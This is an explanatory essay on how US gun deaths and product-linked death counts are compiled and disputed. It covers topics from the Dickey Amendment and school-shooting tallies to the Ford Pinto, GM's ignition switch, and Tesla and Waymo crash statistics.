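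A government risks little by promising zero traffic deaths if it faces no consequences for missing the goal. Congress required states to set safety targets but had no way to make them set reasonable ones or meet them, according to Smart Growth America's *Helping Congress understand their role in solving the epidemic of pedestrian deaths*. Eighteen states set 2018 targets for deaths and injuries among people outside motor vehicles that were higher than their most recent count. Florida, which had publicly committed to Vision Zero, set a target that allowed for more pedestrian deaths.

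## Firearm deaths: official counting restricted, private counting expanded

Guns killed about 44,500 people in the United States in 2024, several thousand more than road crashes did. The government compiles this total from death certificates, and it kept doing so through decades of political fighting over guns. But in 1996 Congress cut off most federal research into why the deaths happened and how to prevent them, and it later restricted data that could connect crime guns to particular sellers. After the Sandy Hook school shooting in 2012, reporters and campaigners began their own tallies, some of which were easy to criticize.

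### Guns in the home

In 1986 Arthur Kellermann, an emergency physician, and Donald Reay, a medical examiner, published a count of gun deaths in King County, Washington, which includes Seattle. Over six years, 398 people died in a home where someone kept the gun that killed them. Kellermann and Reay classed 333 of these deaths as suicides, 41 as criminal homicides, 12 as accidents and 9 as killings in self-protection.

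The first three groups outnumber the last by 43 to 1, a ratio that gun-control groups quoted for years. The ratio depends heavily on which deaths are included, and it falls to about 6 to 1 without the suicides. The last group's count of 9 also includes only attackers who died, so it leaves out homeowners who wounded a burglar or scared one away. Kellermann and Reay acknowledged this omission in the article.

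In his next study, from 1993, Kellermann tried to measure risk. His team compared 388 homicide victims who had died at home with neighbors of the same sex and race and a similar age. About 45 percent of the victims' households kept a gun, compared with 36 percent of the neighbors'. After the team adjusted for differences such as illegal drug use, arrests and earlier violence in the home, the odds of a homicide were 2.7 times as high in homes with guns. Nearly all of the extra risk came from relatives and close acquaintances.

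Critics replied that people in danger buy guns. A woman whose former husband has threatened her may get a pistol, and if he kills her, her death enters the study as a homicide in a home with a gun. Kellermann adjusted for what he could measure, but specific threats are hard to capture. A ratio of 2.7 is also far smaller than the twentyfold difference for smoking and lung cancer, so confounding could explain a much larger share of it.

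### The Dickey Amendment

CDC's injury center had funded the 1993 study. The National Rifle Association (NRA), the country's main gun-rights lobby, saw such research as a publicly funded campaign against guns. Gun-rights writers still cite some researchers' statements from that time. *CDC Restores Study Acknowledging Self-Defense Gun Use Buried During Biden Era* (Hutchison, 2026) quotes a Harvard public health professor of the 1990s who wrote, "I hate guns and cannot imagine why anybody would want to own one."

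In 1996, with the NRA's support, Representative Jay Dickey, an Arkansas Republican, added a sentence to a spending bill barring the use of CDC injury-prevention money "to advocate or promote gun control". Congress also redirected $2.6 million, exactly what the CDC's injury center had spent on firearms research the year before, to research on traumatic brain injury.

The sentence did not prohibit research, as *Frozen Funding on Firearm Research* points out, but officials acted as if it did. They probably did so largely because the agency had just lost $2.6 million, the exact cost of a research program, which showed them what Congress wanted. By 2011 Congress had extended similar language to the National Institutes of Health (NIH).

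Despite the freeze, the National Institute of Justice, the Justice Department's research arm, kept funding studies of policing and gun crime, according to *Public health and criminal justice funding for firearm injury prevention research*. After Sandy Hook, President Obama directed CDC to study the causes of gun violence, but Congress still gave it no money for this. Dickey had changed his mind by then. In 2012 he and Mark Rosenberg, who had run the injury center, wrote a newspaper article calling for research.

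A report accompanying the 2018 spending law stated that CDC could study the causes of gun violence. Congress resumed funding in the 2020 budget, with $12.5 million each for CDC and NIH. Both got the same amount for 2026, and the Dickey Amendment is still in force. *Information Needs and Data Harmonization* repeats a description of the data left by the long funding freeze as "disordered and highly segmented".

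Congress restricted another kind of count in 2003. When police recover a gun, they can ask the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) to trace it to the shop that first sold it. ATF had reported in 2000 that about 1 percent of dealers accounted for 57 percent of the guns it traced to dealers still in business. Large shops sell more guns, so some concentration is not a sign of wrongdoing. An amendment by Representative Todd Tiahrt of Kansas barred ATF from releasing its trace database to the public, and later versions kept the data out of most civil lawsuits. Ralph Nader had complained that nobody could look up road deaths by make of car, and the data Congress withheld came close to an equivalent for guns.

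### What the government still counts

A doctor, coroner or medical examiner certifies each death, and the states send the certificates to the CDC's National Center for Health Statistics. The center codes gun deaths as suicides, homicides, accidents, shootings by police or deaths of unknown intent. The certificate doesn't record who owned the gun, whether it was locked up or what led to the shooting.

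The National Violent Death Reporting System fills part of this gap by linking death certificates to police and coroners' reports. Its designers modeled it on the federal register of fatal road crashes. It began in a few states in 2003 and now covers all fifty, Washington, D.C., and Puerto Rico, at a cost of $16.8 million in 2025, according to CDC. It includes homicides, suicides, killings by police in the line of duty and accidental gun deaths. According to Common Dreams (2025), few people outside universities can get direct access to the files because they are so detailed.

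The Trump administration's 2025 cuts hurt the staff around this system more than the system itself. In the spring, CDC's violence-prevention division lost an estimated three-quarters of its staff, and dozens of employees left the unit behind WISQARS, the public website for looking up injury deaths, according to CALÓ News. The violent-death team appeared to escape that round. In October, Axios' *CDC cuts put injury tracking and prevention in limbo* (2025) reported that the injury center had about 250 of its 700 employees left and that its ability to run the violent-death system was in doubt. MedBound Times' *CDC's Ability to Prevent Injuries Like Drowning, Traumatic Brain Injury And Falls* listed the system among the few programs remaining at the end of that month. Both reports could be accurate, since a program can formally continue after losing the people who process its data.

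The system seems to have kept going. *Senate and House Committees Reject Plan to Eliminate CDC Injury Center* reports that Congress's spending committees refused to abolish the center, and the American Public Health Association's *National Violent Death Reporting System* invited researchers to apply for a 2026 award, run with CDC, for work on the data. But staffing is still a problem. ABC News' *CDC lags in hiring behind other health agencies after DOGE cuts* (2026) reports that, by the CDC union's count, the agency had hired about one person by July 2026 for every six it lost, and that injury prevention is among the fields with funded but idle programs.

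The clearest loss is the count of people who survive being shot, roughly 85,000 a year, or about twice as many as die. The CDC was eliminating its data system for nonfatal gun injuries. *Gun violence and injury prevention efforts stymied by federal funding cuts*, from the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, calls that system the best source on how many of these injuries come from assaults, accidents or self-harm. Deaths are still recorded on death certificates, although the administration also tried to lay off staff at the National Center for Health Statistics during the October 2025 government shutdown (Schoendorf and Lau, 2026, *October 2025 Attempted Workforce Reduction*).

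### Slate and the Gun Violence Archive

Death certificates take months to become national statistics. After a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut in December 2012, the online magazine Slate began a running tally of gun deaths from news reports, working with an anonymous Twitter user who was already collecting such reports. Readers sent in deaths missing from the tally.

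Over the following year, Slate's tally included only about a third of the gun deaths that the CDC later recorded. Newspapers report most homicides but very few suicides, which make up the majority of gun deaths. Slate told its readers about this gap. Its total was still useful as a rough, fast count of homicides, which is probably how most readers understood it.

Michael Klein, a philanthropist and open-government advocate, and Mark Bryant, a retired computer analyst, founded the nonprofit Gun Violence Archive in 2013, and it took up the work in 2014. The archive is a case register whose staff search news and police reports daily and give each incident its own entry. It describes its definition of gun violence as "fully inclusionary", covering murders, accidents, and shootings by police or in self-defense. It takes its suicide counts mostly from the CDC's yearly totals because the news rarely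 reports suicides.

The archive's best-known number is its count of mass shootings, which includes any incident in which four or more people other than the shooter are shot, whether or not they die. News organizations had long used an FBI standard that required four people to be killed. There were 41 mass gun murders in 2023 by the FBI standard, while the archive's definition gives around 600 mass shootings a year, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *What to know before covering the next mass shooting* (2024). For 2017, the archive listed 346 mass shootings and the magazine Mother Jones listed 11. Only two events appeared on both lists and on those kept by the FBI and the gun-control group Everytown for Gun Safety.

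The argument for counting the wounded is reasonable. The Mass Shooting Tracker's *Frequently Asked Questions* points out that a shooting 50 miles from a trauma center is more likely to become a mass murder than the same shooting 5 miles away. Because survival is partly luck, a count of deaths is a noisy measure of how often someone fires at a crowd. The tracker's volunteers also admit that most of them support gun control.

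The broad count can mislead when a reporter attaches it to a rare event. After a gunman killed nine people at a rail yard in San Jose in May 2021, national outlets called it the year's 232nd mass shooting, as Mascia (2021) reported. Few of the other 231 resembled it. Many were gunfights or shootings at parties in which nobody died. TheGunMag, published by the gun-rights group Second Amendment Foundation, contrasted the archive's 417 mass shootings in 2019 with an FBI figure of 30. That comparison is also misleading, because 30 matches the FBI's count of "active shooter" incidents, which excludes gang violence and domestic disputes no matter how many people die in them.

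Even by the archive's definition, mass shootings account for only one or two percent of gun deaths, so both numbers are poor measures of the total.

### Seventy-four school shootings

In June 2014, after a student killed a classmate at an Oregon high school, Everytown circulated a list of 74 school shootings "since Sandy Hook". The number spread quickly because it worked out to almost one a week, and President Obama said in an interview that such shootings now happened weekly.

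Everytown's rule was that someone had fired a gun inside a school building or on school or college grounds, according to news reports. Carroll (2014), in *Have there been 74 school shootings since Sandy Hook?*, sorted the incidents for the fact-checking site PolitiFact:

| Type of incident | Number |
|---|---|
| Attempted mass murder, as at Sandy Hook or Columbine | 10 |
| Other crime, or a personal dispute | 39 |
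| No link to the school community, or outside school hours | 16 |
| Suicide | 6 |
| Accidental discharge | 3 |

Thirty-eight people died in the 74 incidents, 35 of which took place at colleges. In one incident, a man killed himself in the middle of the night in the parking lot of an Iowa school he had no connection to. Yet the rule excluded the killing of six people by a college student in Isla Vista, California, because it happened off campus.

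PolitiFact rated the claim "Mostly False". CNN recounted and found 15 comparable incidents, or about one every five weeks, according to Persaud. The NRA's lobbying arm, NRA-ILA, argued in *Everytown's List of School Shootings Employs Misleading Terms for Emotional Effect* (2014) that mentioning Sandy Hook beside a photograph of a grieving woman implied 74 similar massacres. Everytown's spokeswoman replied that gun violence in schools was a problem whatever the body count, and that "those lives count, too".

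She had a point about the lives, but the list's title invited the comparison with Sandy Hook, and the NRA was right about its effect. A list called "gunfire on school grounds" would have been accurate and passed fact-checking, but it probably wouldn't have reached the president. Gun Culture 2.0's *Unhelpful exaggeration of data on school shootings sets back scholarship* (2014) argued that the episode also hurt serious research on guns.

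After the Parkland, Florida, school shooting in February 2018, news outlets widely reported Everytown's count of 18 school shootings so far that year. Everytown cut the count to 17 after The Washington Post reported that one was a suicide outside a school that had already closed down, according to PolitiFact.

### The official count of 240

The government's own count was much less accurate. The Education Department asked every public school in the country, more than 96,000, whether anyone had fired a gun there during the 2015–16 school year. In the spring of 2018, it reported that nearly 240 schools had had at least one shooting. Reporters for NPR's *The School Shootings That Weren't* (2018) spent three months contacting the nearly 240 schools and could confirm 11 incidents. In 161 cases, the school or district said that no shooting had happened or could not confirm one. About a quarter of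 the schools didn't respond, so the true number may be somewhat above 11.

Cleveland's school district had apparently entered 37 schools on the wrong line of the form. Those schools had actually reported possession of a knife or gun. Officials in Ventura, California, could not recall any of the 26 shootings listed for their district. "I think someone pushed the wrong button," an assistant superintendent told NPR. These two districts accounted for more than a quarter of the total. Santa Monica's officials guessed that a clerk had miscoded an incident involving something like a pair of scissors.

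A survey of this size will almost always overcount a rare event. If one school in 500 ticks the wrong box, 96,000 schools will produce about 190 false reports, making the dozen or two real shootings hard to pick out. Schools that fail to report a real shooting can't offset these errors, because so few schools have one to report.

The department replied that schools were responsible for their own data. When Santa Monica tried to correct its entry that July, the department refused because the deadline had passed a few weeks earlier, though it offered to attach a note.

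Everytown listed 29 shootings for the same school year, and The Washington Post identified 10, according to Child Trends' *Data sources make it difficult to know how many school shootings happen* (2018). The activist count was therefore far closer to the truth than the official one. Everytown had also published its rule for counting shootings and the date and place of every incident, so a critic could check its list in a day or two, while NPR needed three months to check the government's. NSSF, the gun industry's trade association, nevertheless used NPR's work to argue in *Education Department Report Inflates School Incidents, NPR Finds* (2018) that people overestimate gun crime at schools in general.

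### Suicides and self-defense

Gun-rights advocates have two main objections to the national total itself. The first is that it pools suicides with homicides. Suicides make up more than half of the total, but when a politician cites 44,000 gun deaths after a massacre, most listeners think of murder. Pooling them also makes it harder to see which remedy would help, because arresting gun traffickers would do little for a farmer with depression, and a locked gun cabinet at home won't stop a gang shooting.

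Public health researchers count suicides as gun deaths because the gun affects whether the person dies. Most people who attempt suicide with a gun die, while most who use pills survive, and most survivors do not later kill themselves. That is a good reason to count these deaths, but not to combine them with murders in a single figure. CDC's data already separate the two, so both figures can be published without extra work.

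The other objection is that a death tally counts the people guns kill but not the harm guns prevent. Most people who defend themselves with a gun never fire it, so these cases don't appear in any register of deaths. Survey estimates of defensive gun use vary widely. In 1995 the criminologists Gary Kleck and Marc Gertz reported about 2.5 million defensive uses a year, while the government's crime survey gives figures as low as 60,000.

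The larger estimate has the same weakness as the Education Department's 240. It rests on the about 1.3 percent of respondents who answered yes. The country had some 190 million adults, so if one in a hundred wrongly answered yes, that would add 1.9 million false cases. David Hemenway, a Harvard researcher, noted in 1997 that the answers also implied that defenders shot about 200,000 people a year, roughly twice as many as hospitals treated for all gunshot wounds. The crime survey probably undercounts, because only people who report being the victim of a crime get the question about self-defense. The real number, though still large, is very likely much nearer the low end.

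In 2022, the CDC removed from its website an estimate that Americans use guns defensively 60,000 to 2.5 million times a year, after gun-control advocates had argued that surveys can't measure such rare events. It restored the range in August 2026. *The Trump Administration Restores the Gun-Defense Data the Biden CDC Buried* (Lott, 2026) welcomed the change, while *The CDC's New Gun Statistic Has an Alien Abduction Problem* (Armed with Reason, 2026) compared the estimate to a poll in which 2.5 percent of people reported that aliens had abducted them in the past year. *CDC fixes website claims after low-balling data of guns used for self-defense* (Meilstrup, 2026) reports that the CDC had raised the bottom of the range to 500,000 by October. This more than eightfold increase is hard to defend because it leaves out the National Crime Victimization Survey.

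Gun-rights writers cite the death total when it falls. Knighton (2026), in *'Gun Death' Rate Leaves The Trace at a Loss for Reasons Why*, reports that deaths declined in 2026 while gun sales rose. This is weak evidence for or against a link between gun ownership and deaths, because a year's sales add only a few percent to the hundreds of millions of guns Americans already own.

### Why no total led to product standards

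When Congress created the Consumer Product Safety Commission in 1972, it excluded guns and ammunition from the agency's authority. In 1974 a Chicago group tried to get around this by petitioning the commission to ban handgun bullets as a hazardous substance. A court ordered the commission to consider the petition, but in 1976 Congress barred it from restricting ammunition this way. The commission can force a recall of a toy pistol with a dangerous part, but not of a real pistol that fires when dropped. After 1966 a federal agency was responsible for responding to rising car deaths, but no agency had that role for guns.

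Lawsuits had forced concessions from cigarette companies without any such agency, and from 1998 about 30 cities and counties tried the same approach against gun makers. Congress stopped most of these suits with the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act of 2005, which shields makers and sellers from liability when someone commits a crime with their product. The act makes exceptions for defective guns and for companies that knowingly break laws on sales or marketing. Families of Sandy Hook victims used the marketing exception to sue Remington, which made the killer's rifle, over its advertisements. Remington's insurers agreed in 2022 to pay $73 million, but the case did not require any change to the rifle.

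States can still set standards. In 2025 California banned sales of Glock handguns that owners can easily convert to fire automatically with a small device called a switch. The Trace (2025), a gun news outlet whose reporting had informed the ban, wrote that Glock then gave up its long-held position that it had no duty to design pistols that resist switches. This is the closest that counting and reporting have come to changing a gun's design. The national death total played little part in it, because the pressure came from evidence about one device and one maker's pistols, with a large state market at stake.

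### What did pass

After Sandy Hook, several states tightened their gun laws, but a bill to expand federal background checks failed in the Senate in April 2013, with 54 of the 60 votes it needed. States passed at least 53 new school safety laws in 2018 after the Parkland shooting, by NPR's count. Schools spent millions of dollars on security equipment, which required no changes from gun makers.

Congress finally passed a significant gun law in June 2022, a month after gunmen killed 10 people at a supermarket in Buffalo, New York, and 21 at an elementary school in Uvalde, Texas. The Bipartisan Safer Communities Act requires extra checks on gun buyers under 21, bars more people with domestic violence convictions from owning guns, and makes gun trafficking a federal crime. It also pays for mental health care and for state programs that let courts take guns from dangerous people, but it sets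 no standards for guns themselves.

The two shootings clearly set the law's timing, as the senators who negotiated it said, and state legislatures also take up more gun bills after a mass shooting. The rising national total may also have helped the law pass. Gun deaths were flat around the time of Sandy Hook, but they rose 23 percent between 2019 and 2021, to a record 48,830. Road deaths had risen similarly before Congress acted in 1966. Two cases are too few to separate the effect of the trend from everything else that changed in those nine years, including the NRA's financial troubles.

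On June 23, 2022, the day the Senate passed the bill, the Supreme Court struck down New York's strict limits on carrying handguns in public. Justice Stephen Breyer began his dissent with the 45,222 Americans killed by guns in 2020, then cited the Gun Violence Archive's count of 277 mass shootings so far in 2022. Justice Samuel Alito responded by asking what either number had to do with the case. He wrote that New York's law had not stopped the gunman in Buffalo, and he doubted that a ban on carrying guns outside would prevent people from shooting themselves at home.

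## Death counts aimed at one product or company

A national total of road or gun deaths covers a whole industry's products, so no single company has to answer for it. When someone counts the deaths in one model of car, the maker can recall or redesign the car, compensate the families, or dispute the figure. The maker also tends to have the best records of what went wrong. Since the 1966 vehicle safety law, campaigners have been able to complain to a federal regulator, now NHTSA, which can order a recall if it finds a safety defect.

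### The Ford Pinto

The Ford Pinto, a small car first sold in 1970, had its fuel tank behind the rear axle. A hard rear-end collision could push the tank onto bolts on the axle housing and tear the filler pipe loose, and the spilled fuel could catch fire. Dowie (1977) wrote in *Pinto Madness*, an investigation for Mother Jones magazine, that Ford had known "hundreds of people would needlessly burn to death". The article gave a conservative estimate of 500 burn deaths, and possibly as many as 900, counting only people whom the crash itself would not have seriously hurt. It did not show how either number was reached.

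NHTSA opened an investigation soon afterwards. By May 1978 it knew of 38 rear-end collisions in which a Pinto's fuel system was damaged, leaked or burned. Twenty-seven Pinto occupants died in those crashes, one from the impact rather than the fire, and another 24 survived with burns.

The figure of 27 is probably too low. It covers only the cases the agency had heard about, and the federal register of fatal crashes begins in 1975, more than four years after the Pinto went on sale. But the true number can't be close to 500. About two million Pintos were on the road in the mid-1970s, and roughly 310 people per million cars died in them each year, or around 600 a year in crashes of every kind. There were fewer Pintos before that, so 500 burn deaths by 1977 would have been about a fifth of all deaths in Pintos, even though only a few percent of fatal crashes involve any fire.

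The Pinto's rate of 310 deaths per million cars comes from a table of federal fatality data in "The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case," a 1991 article by the law professor Gary Schwartz. The blog Automobile and American Life (2016) reproduces the table. The average for 1975 and 1976 was 313 for the Toyota Corolla, 374 for the Volkswagen Beetle, and about 295 for the AMC Gremlin. Pintos made up 1.9 percent of cars and 1.9 percent of fatal crashes with some fire. Schwartz conceded that the Pinto did somewhat worse than other small cars in deaths from fire after a rear-end collision. The lawsuits were about those deaths, and an average overall death rate does not justify the failure to make a cheap fix.

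Schwartz also pointed out that the "Pinto memo", which many people took as Ford's reason for not fixing the Pinto's tank, was part of Ford's case to NHTSA against a proposed standard. The memo was about fuel leaks in rollovers and covered all American cars and light trucks. It estimated that a design change would prevent 180 burn deaths, 180 serious burn injuries and 2,100 burned vehicles a year. Ford valued these at $200,000, $67,000 and $700 each, for a total of $49.5 million. The change would cost $11 for each of 12.5 million vehicles, or $137 million. The $200,000 value for a life came from NHTSA.

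In 1974 the Center for Auto Safety, a campaign group, petitioned NHTSA to recall the Pinto, but the agency did not find enough evidence to act. The publicity from the article clearly helped persuade it to look again. It is hard to say how much the inflated figure of 500 deaths contributed, because the article also included internal documents and crash tests. NHTSA based its eventual finding on its own cases and crash tests, so the legal case against the Pinto did not depend on that figure.

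The exaggeration later helped Ford's defenders. A columnist who had repeated the popular belief about exploding Pintos heard from a Ford manager, looked into it and published *My Somewhat Begrudging Apology To Ford Pinto* in WardsAuto, which contrasts the common belief in thousands of deaths with the figure of 27. The column credits Schwartz with establishing that figure, though he took it from NHTSA. If Mother Jones had printed a few dozen deaths and explained where they came from, Ford's defenders would have had much less to debunk.

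### General Motors: 13, 303 and 124

In February 2014, General Motors recalled 1.37 million cars in the United States because the ignition switch could slip out of the "run" position while someone was driving. That shut off the engine and could cut power to the airbags. Within two years, three very different death counts were circulating.

| Deaths | Who counted | What the count included |
|---|---|---|
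| 13 | General Motors | Deaths the company had itself linked to the switch |
| 303 | Friedman Research, for the Center for Auto Safety | Front-seat deaths in two models when the airbags did not deploy, excluding rear impacts |
| 124 | A compensation fund under the lawyer Kenneth Feinberg | Death claims the fund accepted |

GM counted only deaths in frontal crashes in which the airbags had failed. When a 2006 crash in Wisconsin killed two teenagers, it counted the girl in the front seat but not the one in the back.

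The second count came from the federal register of fatal crashes. Of the 1,148 deaths in crashes of 2005–07 Chevrolet Cobalts and 2003–07 Saturn Ions, Friedman Research counted the 303 that fit its rule. It did not analyze what had caused the crashes (Autoblog, 2014), and airbags are designed not to deploy in many side impacts and rollovers. GM called drawing conclusions from the raw data "pure speculation" (CNNMoney, 2014), which was a fair criticism of the number despite GM's stake in the matter. The search was also too narrow, since it left out the other five recalled models (AutoInformed, *CAS Says GM Ignition Switch Airbag Failure Caused 303 Deaths*).

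A comparison group would have made the count of 303 deaths much more useful. Suppose the airbags had not deployed in 20 percent of deaths in similar cars with sound switches. The same share of the 1,148 deaths is about 230, which would leave an excess of 73 to explain. That excess would still have been a statistical estimate, like the smoking totals, but much harder to dismiss.

In *'303 deaths'*, a comment for the trade paper Automotive News, Anantharaman predicted that the number would "take on a life of its own" and called it misleading but significant. One reason to consider it significant is that the data belonged to NHTSA. Such a crude search could not show that the switch had killed anyone, but it could have prompted the agency to ask why so many airbags in two small cars had not deployed.

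Feinberg's fund reached its count of 124 deaths by examining claims one at a time. Families filed 473 death claims, and the fund rejected 349 of them. GM set no cap on the payments and had no say in who qualified. The fund's final report, which Autoblog (2015) printed in full, explains that the fund did no engineering analysis of whether the switch had caused a particular death. The fund also disregarded any driver fault. In 92 of the 124 accepted death claims, the file contained clear evidence of speeding, alcohol or drug use, an unfastened seat belt or something similar.

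Ignoring the driver's fault makes sense if the question is whether an airbag would have saved someone, because a drunk driver needs one as much as a sober driver. But it means the 124 probably include some people who would have died even with a working switch. The count also misses deaths for which nobody filed a claim before the deadline or too little evidence survived. The fund's count is the best of the three, but it measures how many families had a good enough case for compensation under generous rules. The total rose from 13 to 124 largely because GM no longer decided what counted as proof.

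### Deaths with Tesla's software engaged

Tesla sells two driver-assistance systems. Autopilot steers and controls speed, mainly on highways, while Full Self-Driving (FSD) also makes turns and handles intersections. Both are "Level 2" systems, which means the driver must watch the road at all times. Counting deaths is harder with these systems than with a switch or a fuel tank, because the system may be on during a crash it had nothing to do with, or the driver may turn it off just before a crash it caused.

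The best-known activist count is TeslaDeaths, a website where volunteers list every fatal crash they can find involving a Tesla, regardless of who was at fault. They separate deaths in which someone claimed that Autopilot was on from those in which this was confirmed. Public testimony filed with the Oregon Legislature cited 65 reported deaths involving Autopilot by October 2025, 54 of which federal investigations or expert testimony had verified.

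The regulator's figures are lower. Since 2016 NHTSA has opened nearly 50 special crash investigations of Teslas in which it suspected that driver assistance was in use, and about two dozen people died in those crashes, according to The Straits Times' *Tesla crash under investigation in US* (2026). These figures are not a total, because they cover only crashes the agency chose to examine. In April 2024 it finished a review of 956 crashes between January 2018 and August 2023, in which 29 people had died. The agency concluded that the systems did too little to keep drivers engaged, according to The Verge Today's *Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving linked to hundreds of crashes*.

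### The crash-reporting order

In 2021 NHTSA ordered carmakers and operators of automated vehicles to report certain crashes. A company must report a crash if a Level 2 system was in use within 30 seconds of it and at least one of these things happened: someone died or went to the hospital, an airbag deployed, or the car hit a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. The rules are stricter for automated driving systems, which are meant to do all the driving.

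The Trump administration loosened the order. Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles* reports that there had been speculation about a repeal when the administration took office. Since June 2025, companies have had five days to report a death instead of one, and they no longer have to report a Level 2 crash merely because a vehicle was towed. NHTSA's *Supporting Statements Part A* (2026) estimates that the yearly paperwork has fallen from 31,319 hours to 19,208. It argues that one-day reports were burdensome and of little use because the agency's staff often did not follow up for several days. Deaths remain reportable, so the amendment should not have changed the death count much, but it makes the number of crashes before and after June 2025 hard to compare.

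Mondaq reported that NHTSA planned in 2025 to propose a permanent rule because the reporting order was due to expire in April 2026. In May 2026, the agency was seeking approval for three more years of reporting, after an earlier notice drew fourteen comments.

Tesla accounts for about 85 percent of all Level 2 reports, or nearly 4,000 crashes, according to Electrek's *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data*. This does not show that its systems are worse than other companies'. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that companies don't have to report how many cars they have on the road or how far those cars travel. Tesla's cars can also send it crash data automatically. A maker without that technology may never hear of a crash unless the owner mentions it and says the system was on, so it can look safer because it learns of fewer crashes.

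Companies may ask NHTSA to keep three fields of their reports confidential: the software version, whether the system was designed for that road, and the narrative of what happened. Electrek found that Tesla had blacked out 99.9 percent of its narratives, while GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota withheld essentially none.

Electrek, a news site about electric cars, has been matching the redacted reports to crashes in the local press. Its reporters convert the time in the federal report to local time, check the city, the vehicle and the death, and confirm that no other crash that month fits. By October 15, 2026, they had matched nine fatal crashes. The original news coverage had not mentioned driver assistance in any of them. One was a head-on collision in Vineland, New Jersey, in August that killed a 68-year-old school board member. Police said the Tesla's driver had lost control, but Tesla marked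 the system "Verified Engaged" in its report (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median*). Hill and Parkinson (2026) reported further matches in November in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*.

Nine is a small part of any plausible total, because the method works only when a local paper covered the crash in enough detail. Crashes are also rising in the federal data. Tesla reported a record 236 for July 2026, four of them fatal (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla's record month*). Electrek concedes that Tesla owners probably drive more miles with such systems than other companies' customers do. If those miles are growing quickly, the risk per mile could be falling even in a month with a record number of crashes, but the public has no figures to check this.

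An automated driving system can also be engaged during a fatal crash without being at fault. On June 19, 2026, a Tesla Model 3 crashed into a house in Katy, Texas, and killed a 76-year-old woman inside. The driver told sheriff's deputies that an automated system had been on. Tesla's head of self-driving replied that the driver had overridden it by pressing the accelerator all the way down, and had reached 73 miles per hour. Federal investigators confirmed the override the next month (Campbell, 2026, *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash*). In two of Electrek's other cases, in Florida and Arizona, the Tesla was standing still in a live highway lane when another vehicle hit it from behind. A car stopped in fast traffic is much stronger evidence of a software fault than a floored accelerator is, but a simple tally counts each death equally.

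The same difficulty arises with Tesla's robotaxis. Electrek reported that in two of their crashes, a remote human operator had taken over and driven the car into a fence or a barricade.

### Safety rates from Tesla and Waymo

Tesla responds to these counts by comparing rates. Its executives have called a car using FSD "10x safer" than one with a human driver, and Elon Musk, its chief executive, has shown a chart claiming 85 percent fewer crashes. Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal drew on a Reuters investigation to explain what was wrong with the comparison in a letter to NHTSA, which Markey's office (2026) published in June.

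In its comparison, Tesla counted crashes of its own cars in which an airbag deployed. For other cars, it used crashes in which a vehicle needed towing, a much larger group that includes many milder collisions, even though a separate federal figure for airbag crashes existed. Tesla also compared its fairly new cars with the whole American fleet, which is older and lacks many modern safety features.

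Tesla counts a crash as involving FSD only if the system was on at impact or in the five seconds before, while the federal order uses a 30-second window. At 70 miles per hour, a car covers about 500 feet in five seconds and more than half a mile in 30. Neither window is obviously correct, but Tesla chose the one that makes its product look better. The shorter window misses a crash if the driver takes the wheel as the car gets into trouble and hits something six seconds later, while the longer one includes crashes that happen well after the driver has taken over.

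Electrek's *Tesla's own AI trainers don't trust 'Full Self-Driving' or its safety stats* reports that Reuters found Tesla's statistics inflated the safety of Full Self-Driving (FSD) about threefold. Tesla has also claimed a sevenfold safety advantage, and dividing that by three leaves a little over two, before adjusting for newer cars. Seven former Tesla workers who had labeled its driving videos told Reuters they wouldn't trust FSD to drive them, according to a reprint in Carrier Management (2026). Their distrust is weaker evidence than the arithmetic, because people who review failures as part of their job see an unusual number of them.

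Waymo, which runs taxis with nobody in the driver's seat, has a better method. In 2025, researchers working for or with the company published a peer-reviewed study of 56.7 million driverless miles. They compared Waymo's crashes with those of human drivers in the same cities and on similar streets, using matching definitions of a crash, and found that Waymo had about 80 percent fewer injury crashes per mile. Waymo also publishes its mileage and a list of its crashes, so outsiders can redo the calculations. Because the software drove every mile counted, no one has to determine whether a human was driving when a crash happened.

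That study covered too few miles to show much about deaths. At the national rate of 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would be expected to have about 0.6 deaths in 56.7 million miles, so a total of zero or one would not show a difference from human drivers. A company would need about 272 million miles without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that it beat the national rate. Even then, the result would depend on which deaths were counted. In January 2025 a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of vehicles stopped in traffic, one of them an empty Waymo, and killed a person in another. A list of fatal crashes involving Waymos has to include that death.

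### What made the companies act

In May 1978 NHTSA announced that the Pinto had a safety defect and scheduled a public hearing for June 14. On June 9 Ford gave in and agreed to recall 1.5 million cars, while still denying the defect and saying that it wanted to end public concern. A jury had added to the pressure in February by awarding $125 million in punitive damages to Richard Grimshaw, who was badly burned in a Pinto fire at the age of 13. His lawyers had used Ford's own crash tests to show that the company knew about the problem with the tank. The judge cut the award to $3.5 million. In September, as the law professor Richard Epstein described, an Indiana grand jury indicted Ford over three deaths, accusing it of recklessly designing the car. A jury acquitted the company in 1980, long after the recall had begun.

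The regulator had little to do with discovering the defect in GM's ignition switch. GM's engineers had known of problems with the switch since 2001, and after 2004 they closed an inquiry into it without acting, according to Fortune (2015). NHTSA staff looked at the airbag failures more than once but opened no formal investigation. The defect came to light through a lawsuit over the death of Brooke Melton, a nurse in Georgia. An engineer working for her parents took switches apart and found that GM had changed the part without changing its number. In the spring of 2013 their lawyer questioned the GM engineer responsible under oath, testimony that Canadian Underwriter's *General Motors ignition switch deaths total 124 as compensation fund nears completion* (2015) mentions. The recall followed in February 2014, a month before anyone published the figure of 303. GM's costs passed $2 billion,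 including a $900 million settlement with the Justice Department, as Reuters reported.

NHTSA began investigating Tesla's Autopilot in August 2021 because Teslas had hit stationary emergency vehicles in 11 crashes, only one of them fatal. In December 2023, Tesla recalled two million cars, nearly all it had sold in the United States, and updated their software to give inattentive drivers more warnings. Four months later, NHTSA began investigating whether the update worked. It has since opened an investigation covering 2.88 million cars over traffic violations under Full Self-Driving. In March 2026, it escalated another investigation, covering 3.2 million cars, over crashes in poor visibility. That investigation had started with four crashes and one death.

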